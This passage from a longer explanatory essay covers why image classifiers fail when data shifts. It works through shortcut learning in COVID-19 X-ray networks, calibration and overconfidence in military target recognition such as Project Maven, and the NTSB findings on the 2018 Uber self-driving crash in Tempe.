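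DeGrave and colleagues also assembled a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to offer fewer shortcuts. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks were almost perfect within their own dataset, with AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995, but scored only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other. Since guessing scores 0.5, they lost roughly half or more of their advantage over chance. Simpler networks also did worse on the other dataset. The gap remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not fully explain it.

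One of two techniques that helped to identify the cues was the saliency map, which shows the pixels that affect a network's output. To make one, software gradually turns a reference image, here an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19, into the image under study, and assigns each pixel its share of the change in output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

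The team also trained two image-to-image networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Further networks were trained to tell the converted images from real ones, which pushed the converters to reproduce any visible difference between the two groups. An additional loss penalised the converters if converting an image and then converting it back did not restore the original. The converters changed the density of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of disease, but they also added or removed text markers and altered the image borders.

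The researchers then edited X-rays by hand to confirm that these features mattered. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50% (from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds). Moving another patient's shoulders to the top of the picture raised the estimate from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Both edits changed the output more than nearly all of 1,000 edits that used random patches of the same size.

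DeGrave and his co-authors conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, though they didn't measure that share directly. Some shortcuts work in both datasets, so even the scores on outside data may overstate how well the networks recognise the disease. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

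### Why training prefers a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many seemingly separate failures of deep learning share this cause. Their example is a network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network can classify every training image correctly by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, and nothing in the data indicates which rule people want. A standard network learned position, and did no better than guessing when tested with the shapes in other corners.

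The paper gives several reasons why training tends to produce such rules. Gradient descent favours simple functions, and once a network has learned one good predictor, learning others does little to reduce a standard loss. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it could not have used position in the stars and moons task. Larger datasets don't necessarily help, because most photographs of cows will still show them on grass.

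A small invented example shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a disease. A text marker on the X-ray agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, while the visible signs in the lungs agree with it in 80%. The two err independently. The best way to combine them is to add their log odds:

marker: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94  lungs: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

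When the marker and the lungs point to different answers, an ideally trained network always follows the marker. It therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as a network that uses only the marker, and scores 95% on a held-out test. A network that uses only the lungs scores 80%, so choosing by test score would select the wrong network.

At a new site, the marker agrees with the diagnosis only 50% of the time. The combined network is right in half of all cases, while the network that uses only the lungs is still right in 80%. The combined network's AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.65, a drop similar to that of the COVID-19 detectors, but its confidence does not fall. When the marker and the lungs agree, its confidence is 98.7% and its accuracy is 80%. When they disagree, its confidence is 83% and its accuracy is 20%.

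The loss function also slows the learning of the lung signs. With the usual logarithmic loss, if the network assigns probability p to the right answer for an image, that image pushes the network's log odds towards the right answer with strength 1 − p. At the start, p is 0.5 for every image. Once the network has learned to assign 95% probability to the answer the marker indicates, the average push towards using the lungs is about a fifth of what it was.

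### Equal scores, different models

If the marker agrees with the diagnosis in only 80% of the training images, it is as reliable a cue as the lungs. When the two cues disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a network that relies on either one scores 80% on the held-out test. At the new site, a network that relies on the lungs still scores 80%, while one that relies on the marker scores 50%. The random numbers used to start training may determine which cue the network learns.

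D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently on data from another distribution, the held-out test gives no basis for choosing between them. With the 95% marker, by contrast, the shortcut raises the test score, and any well-trained network will use it.

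The researchers trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values of the last training stage. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration (agreement between confidence and accuracy) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment with a skin-disease classifier gave weaker evidence that the copies performed differently on some skin types.

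The same effect was stronger in ordinary photographs. The team trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score was a poor predictor of its score on damaged images. This is compatible with the straight lines Miller and colleagues found, because they compared networks whose standard scores were many points apart.

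Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of networks because one set of training instructions can produce a range of models. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing each trained model for the behaviour its users need. Engineers can score a model separately on each camera type or patient group, test it on deliberately shifted data, or change one feature of an image and see whether the answer changes.

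### Training methods against shortcuts

Varied training data did the most to help networks handle new photographs, and the obvious medical equivalent is to collect X-rays from several hospitals. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana. But the five artificial training sets show that pooling also creates a shortcut if the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Balancing the disease rates across hospitals removes that particular shortcut.

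Other methods change the training objective. Group-robust training gives more weight to whichever group of examples has the largest errors. In the example with the 95% marker, one group could be the images in which the marker agrees with the diagnosis, and the other those in which it doesn't. A network that follows the marker gets all of the first group right and none of the second, while one that reads the lungs gets 80% of each. Group-robust training would therefore favour the network that reads the lungs, which scores 15 points lower on the ordinary test but 30 points higher at the new site.

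However, someone has to know the groups, and each group must contain some images. In the American COVID-19 dataset, every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another, so a model had no exceptions to learn from. Janizek told the Allen School that methods for reducing such associations don't work when the association is perfect.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes looking for features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. The method divides the training data into environments, such as hospitals, and seeks features φ for which a single classifier w is the best choice in every environment e:

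w minimises R(w ∘ φ; Pₑ) for every e

Here Pₑ is the distribution of examples in environment e. Suppose the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images at one hospital and 85% at another. Its ideal weight is 2.94 at the first and ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 at the second, while the ideal weight for the lung feature is 1.39 at both. The method should therefore drop the marker and keep the lung feature. If the marker were equally reliable at both hospitals, the method would have no basis for rejecting it.

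The paper tested the idea on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but misled at test time. Its network did worse than an ordinary one on the training data but better on the test data. Later experiments were less encouraging. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of the method can fail on coloured digits, most clearly when colour is the reliable feature and shape is not. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), the method did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits, while converting the images to greyscale worked perfectly.

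Removing a known shortcut has also worked on X-rays. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained so that its output did not depend on whether the X-ray beam had entered from the patient's front or back. The network outperformed a standard one on images from an outside hospital. But engineers must identify a shortcut before they can remove it.

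### DomainBed

Each new training method tended to come with its own datasets and way of choosing settings, so the claims were hard to compare. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test with nine methods and seven collections of images. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object. The researchers hid one domain, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 combinations of settings per method and repeated the whole study three times, training a total of 45,900 networks.

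Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods when every method had the same network and the same number of trials. It also beat the best published results on four of the collections by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points, but that comparison is not entirely fair, because on three of the four it used a larger network than most earlier work had.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that part of the problem is how engineers choose a method's settings. Engineers normally keep the version that does best on held-out data, but they have no data from the unseen domain. Held-out data from the training domains may favour the shortcut the method is supposed to prevent. If researchers use test-domain data to choose settings instead, the results no longer show how the method would do in a new place. They therefore consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its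 settings.

DomainBed does not prove that specialised training is useless, because none of its seven collections contains medical images and a method can only help if its assumptions fit the data. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that many methods fail because the penalty they add to the loss makes the network worse at the task itself. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as the training error allows. The 2026 thesis *Robust deep learning under distribution shift* also reports improvements on similar benchmarks, using a method that separates domain-specific features from those that hold across domains.

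### Better data and outside tests

Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the positive images from the negative ones. The networks detected both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

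*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging. It adds that more data does not necessarily help, and offers software that flags images in large collections for people to inspect.

Some medical networks still work well at new hospitals. Zech and his colleagues cite a large study by Ting and colleagues of retinal photographs, in which AUCs at outside hospital systems ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. Even the lowest is far above chance, but the range is wide enough that a hospital would need to test the network on its own patients.

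A good score at many hospitals can be misleading if the same shortcut exists in all of them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both their datasets, so either could serve as a cue to COVID-19 wherever it correlated with the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, so a network that had learned to detect tubes could do well on stored images from any hospital. In an emergency department, it might miss patients who have not yet been treated.

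## The Air Force missile recogniser that was confident and wrong

Researchers could work out why the X-ray networks failed because they had the images and could retrain the networks. Outsiders can rarely do this with military software, and one well-known failure is public only because a general talked about it. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program did well on the first task but was right only about 25% of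 the time on the second.

Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence, which he put at 90%. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The public record consists of these few remarks, with no technical report to show how many images the test used or what counted as a right answer when an image contained several missiles. The 90% could be the average confidence score or the share of answers the program was sure of. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell which change caused the poor results. The type of missile is also uncertain. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes a surface-to-air missile, but Defense One mentions those only as an example of things that are hard to photograph, so HotHardware may have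 mistaken the example for the missile in the test. Air Force Times retold the story in 2026 and placed the test in "real conditions", a detail that does not appear in Defense One's report.

If the program's average confidence was 90%, a machine that relied on that figure to choose the action with the lower expected harm would have made bad decisions. Suppose that hitting the wrong object is four times as bad as letting a missile go, so that the machine fires only when the probability of a missile is above 80%. At 90%, firing has an expected harm of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, compared with 0.9 for holding fire, so the machine fires. If the true probability is 25%, firing has an expected harm of 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is twelve times the 0.25 for holding fire. With an equally inaccurate program that reported 25% confidence, the machine would have held fire.

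### How a score becomes a confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each possible answer, and a formula converts the scores into confidences. With only two answers, "missile" and "no missile", a single score z is enough:

confidence in "missile" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and the inputs with that score form the boundary between the two answers. In the simplest classifier, which adds up weighted features of the input, the score is proportional to the distance from this boundary. An input with a score of 2 gets a confidence of 0.88. An input three times as far from the boundary on the same side has a score of 6 and gets a confidence of 0.998. The implied chance of error falls from 12% to 0.25%, although the second input may be far from anything in the training data. The formula uses only the score, which doesn't measure how many similar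 examples the classifier has learned from.

A hypothetical recogniser might add two points to the score for every long, bright shape in the image. One such shape would give a confidence of 0.88 and three would give 0.998, even if all three were drainage pipes. The Air Force program also went from one object to several, but its features are not public, so this is only one way the error could have arisen.

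With more than two answers, networks usually use the softmax formula:

confidence in answer k = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

The confidences always add up to 1, and they depend only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of 10, 4 and 4 give the first class a confidence of 0.995, and so do scores of −10, −16 and −16. An object that belongs to none of the classes can therefore be assigned to one of them with a confidence near 1.

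### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, have this problem in an extreme form. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a larger and larger factor eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows steadily, and the confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

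Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. The researchers therefore tested networks on real pictures and on random noise. The table shows the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Only the first row is for images from the categories the network was trained on. With ten categories, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with added noise images |
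|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Objects from 100 other categories | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

The last column shows the effect of a remedy that Hein and his co-authors proposed. During training, they added noise images, searched near each one for the variant that gave the highest confidence, and penalised the network for that confidence. The method worked very well on noise and fairly well on house numbers, without increasing errors on the original task. But it had almost no effect on photographs of other objects, which look more like the training images. A missile seen from a new angle is probably more like those photographs than like noise.

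Another remedy changes the network itself. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper, adds an extra class whose score overtakes the others as an input moves away from the training data. This provably rules out the extreme case in Hein's theorem. However, the guarantee only covers inputs very far from the data, and a modest change of camera angle may not move an image that far.

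### Calibration and its measurement

A perfectly calibrated network is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a network falls short, engineers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

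ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here n is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. Suppose 600 answers have a confidence of 95% and 540 of them (90%) are right, while 400 have a confidence of 70% and 240 of them (60%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points. If the Air Force program had an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 25%, its calibration error was at least 65 points, whatever the choice of bins.

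A low calibration error across a whole test can hide severe overconfidence in some conditions. The invented detector is right 98% of the time by day and 60% by night. If it gives every answer a confidence of 96.1%, it is perfectly calibrated on its makers' test, in which 5% of the images show night scenes, but its confidence at night is 36 points too high.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On small photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while a newer 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. Calibration errors tended to be larger in larger networks and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights.

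The training loss may explain this overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by assigning higher probabilities to those answers. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss for that image from 0.105 to 0.010, although the answer stays the same. In one experiment, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% later in training, but its loss on those images rose because its probabilities became less accurate.

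Guo and his co-authors recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the scores by a single number T, the temperature, before converting them into confidences. They choose the T that minimises the loss on labelled images the network did not train on. If T is 3, a score of 6 becomes 2 and the confidence drops from 0.998 to 0.88. The order of the answers does not change, so accuracy stays the same. The correction worked surprisingly well on most of the datasets they tried, and it is still standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a network after training.

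### Calibration on altered images

Temperature scaling assumes that the images used to choose T come from the same distribution as the images the system classifies in use. With T = 3, an unfamiliar input with a score of 18 still gets a confidence of 0.998. Hein and colleagues point out that no fixed temperature can prevent near-certain predictions far from the training data, because the scores can keep growing.

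Smaller shifts can also make a model's confidence unreliable. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared temperature scaling with several other methods on images, text and advertising data. On photographs altered with 16 kinds of distortion like those in ImageNet-C, both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error on mildly distorted images. The error rose significantly on heavily distorted ones, though temperature scaling still did better than no correction.

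The best method for large shifts was an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting values, whose confidences are averaged. Suppose three networks give "missile" probabilities of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.10. The first alone would be nearly certain, but the average is 0.46. Ensembles help when their members disagree about unfamiliar images, but not when they have all learned the same shortcut. Ovadia and his co-authors used ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help with medium or large shifts.

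These experiments used networks from the 2010s, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current models. Newer designs may be better calibrated on familiar images, but any correction fitted to familiar images can still fail on others. To check either calibration or accuracy in a new place, engineers need labelled images from that place.

### Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, has a longer public record than the program Simpson described. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an early report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials in the Middle East. But *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says the software labelled clouds as flying school buses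 in Somalia in 2017, and trees as people in Afghanistan the next year.

The models improved in Afghanistan but performed worse in other landscapes. According to the review, models with a 70% success rate there dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of yellow dust. Manson told The Wire China that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the software could not recognise objects in snow or detect when a tank had lost its turret. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

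The Maven team then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the software. The scores began to recover, which supports Simpson's view that better training data can fix such a failure. But the recovery took time, and the team could collect those images only after the tanks had arrived. Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One quotes on the Air Force test, doubts that this approach can keep up. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) argues that each new sensor and each new set of conditions may require a large amount of new data.

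Someone also has to notice the failure. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who saw Maven's algorithms get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve them. The soldiers could do this because they were reviewing the output.

The Maven percentages are hard to compare with one another because the accounts do not say whether the figures measure the share of real objects the software found or the share of its detections that were correct. Manson says the team struggled to test accuracy partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The accounts show that accuracy fell, but none gives confidence scores, so it is unclear whether confidence fell too.

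Long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that would leave human analysts with 10,000 false detections to weed out. If the software also found 260 real targets there, only about 2.5% of its detections would be correct.

By 2026 Maven had grown into a much larger system combining many sources of intelligence, and US forces were using it in the war with Iran. In March the Pentagon decided to give it a permanent place in its budget. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* collects official claims about its speed and number of users but gives no figure for recognition accuracy. The newest information on accuracy again comes from Manson. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss a summer 2025 demonstration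 for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US officer. Software trained on a huge collection of images of Chinese vessels could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says automatic target recognition on drones has not been successful so far. She told The Wire China that on a boat with a single camera, even a drop of sea spray can interfere with tracking.

Some planners would accept such errors in a war at sea. According to Manson, they argue that once commercial ships have had time to leave a declared war zone, nearly everything still there will be hostile. A detection would then be more likely to be correct and a mistake less likely to kill civilians, so a weapon could reasonably fire at a lower confidence. But this argument depends on the commercial ships having left, and the software would still have to avoid friendly ships.

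In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force's Luke Cropsey favours keeping AI to narrow tasks in which operators have a good idea of what the answer should look like, so that they can second-guess the software. An operator who expected to see missiles could have caught many of the errors in Simpson's test, given enough time to look at each image. When a weapon acts alone, no operator is there to check the software's answer. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's algorithms are now also used in an attack drone called Goalkeeper and an explosive-laden jet ski called Whiplash, which could both be sent to find and attack targets on their own.

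## The Uber test car that kept changing its mind about a pedestrian

A fatal crash on an American road leaves a much fuller record than the Air Force test, which the public knows only from a general's remarks. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

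The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, but never slowed down for her. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules the software followed in those seconds.

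### How the software predicted a path

The car had eight radars, several cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then used a goal that depended on the label and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict where the object would go.

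When the software labelled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it usually assigned it the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, which it treated as stationary and ignored unless the object was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because it was not designed to account for people crossing there. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian.

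Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. This mattered because a speed estimate needs at least two positions:

speed = (new position − old position) / time between them

With only one usable position, the software could not calculate the object's speed and usually predicted that it would stay still. Herzberg walked roughly 9 metres across the road between the first detection and the impact, at about 1.7 metres per second. A straight line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane.

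### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | |
| 5.2 | other | standing still | |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating several times | standing still or along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | |
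| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph over this period, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Early accounts differ slightly from the final timeline. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the investigators' first findings, puts the detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the decision that the car needed to brake at 1.3 seconds.

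The labels were wrong throughout, but a stable wrong label would not necessarily have helped. Whenever the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to assign a goal and use some tracking history, it predicted that Herzberg would move along the left lane. When the label changed, it predicted that she would not move. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, although she was walking in that direction. Three tenths of a second later, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

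By a rough calculation, the car could still have stopped within Uber's braking limits if the software had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, even if it labelled the pedestrian a bicycle. The car was then about 48 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking from 45 mph, and about 42 metres in total to stop.

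### The second without braking

If avoiding a collision required braking beyond either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she got no alert when it began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

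Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This was a real concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking. But failing to brake for a pedestrian is a far worse error than a false alarm, and Uber's design relied on the operator to prevent that error.

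When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph, assuming no delay in the brakes. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. The second lost to suppression may have made the impact worse, but the car had already predicted her path too late to stop in time.

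The Volvo also came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber set up the car to switch this system off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency brakes prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, so it probably shows the system at its best. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

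### Was it a failure of deep learning?

An early commentary on the investigation, *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, concluded that the main problem was a failure of Uber's perception system. It is unclear whether deep learning was to blame. A perception system's labels usually come from a trained network, and the NTSB says that the development of automated driving relies on machine learning, but its detailed account of Uber's software does not identify the type of classifier or describe any training data. Side views of people pushing bicycles at night may have been rare in that data, but this is a guess.

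Most of the other known causes were engineers' choices about how to use the labels. The table shows what Uber changed before it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Design at the time of the crash | Change after the crash |
|---|---|
| A new label erased the tracking history | The software uses all earlier positions, whatever the label |
| No goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | Crossing there is a possible goal |
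| Braking suppressed for one second in an emergency | No suppression |
| No hard braking if a collision was unavoidable | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
| Volvo's warning and emergency brakes switched off | Both stay on, and Uber's radars use a different frequency |

A steady "pedestrian" label might have let the old software predict the crossing from Herzberg's speed, which is the strongest evidence against the recogniser. But software that kept her earlier positions could also have prevented the crash, because it could have worked out that something was moving into the car's lane without knowing what it was.

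Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact, predicted her path, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The test doesn't show how much the classifier was to blame, because the new version had new rules for path prediction and braking as well as better labels. Uber also ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew about.

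Uber could have foreseen that people would cross outside a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber even trained its operators for this situation, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software could not properly represent it. More training images alone would not have supplied the missing goal or stopped the software from discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions.

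The NTSB considered object identification difficult for any automated driving system and argued that developers should expect errors and provide other layers of protection. On that view, Herzberg's death resulted from both a recognition error and the decisions that made the error so dangerous, so a failure of deep learning does not fully explain the crash.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. She grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She told investigators that she had been using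 the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time.

The street lights were bright enough for an attentive driver to see Herzberg, and investigators estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which she may have made because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

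Uber had made the operator's job harder. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, still used two, according to Fortune (2019). Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. The checks Uber did make had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones in less than a year, which should have warned the company. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety.

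Visual Expert, a commentator's website, criticises the Board for leaving the driving system's own faults out of the contributing factors. The omission does make the official cause sound more like one employee's distraction than the timeline supports. But the Board did find that Uber failed to manage the risk that its software would misclassify a pedestrian and mispredict her path. It also criticised the braking rules and the decision to switch off Volvo's system without fully replacing its functions.

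When testing resumed, Uber again put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The company reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing braking, but results at 25 mph are weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur at 45 mph.

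### Objects without a reliable label

Keeping an object's history makes a wrong label less dangerous. Path prediction can also use more of the classifier's output. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out that prediction software typically uses only an object's most likely class, even when the classifier supplies a probability for every class. Suppose the probabilities for "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22 at one moment and 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22 at the next. The probabilities have barely changed, but the top label switches from "vehicle" to "other", which would have erased the object's history under Uber's old rules. Ivanovic and colleagues fed all the probabilities into the path prediction and found that this made it significantly more accurate when the class was uncertain. The timeline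 from Tempe contains no confidence scores, so it is unclear whether the labels there changed because of such small shifts in probability.

Another approach is to treat whatever the classifier cannot identify as a possible obstacle. The NTSB does not list such a general rule among Uber's changes, though the new software could use an unknown object's earlier positions to predict its path. To do more, a car must first work out which sensor readings belong to the same unknown object. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a network that compares each lidar point with typical features of the known objects around it. The network groups points that match none of them into clusters and treats each cluster as a separate unknown object. The method found both known and unknown objects better than competing methods on two large driving datasets.

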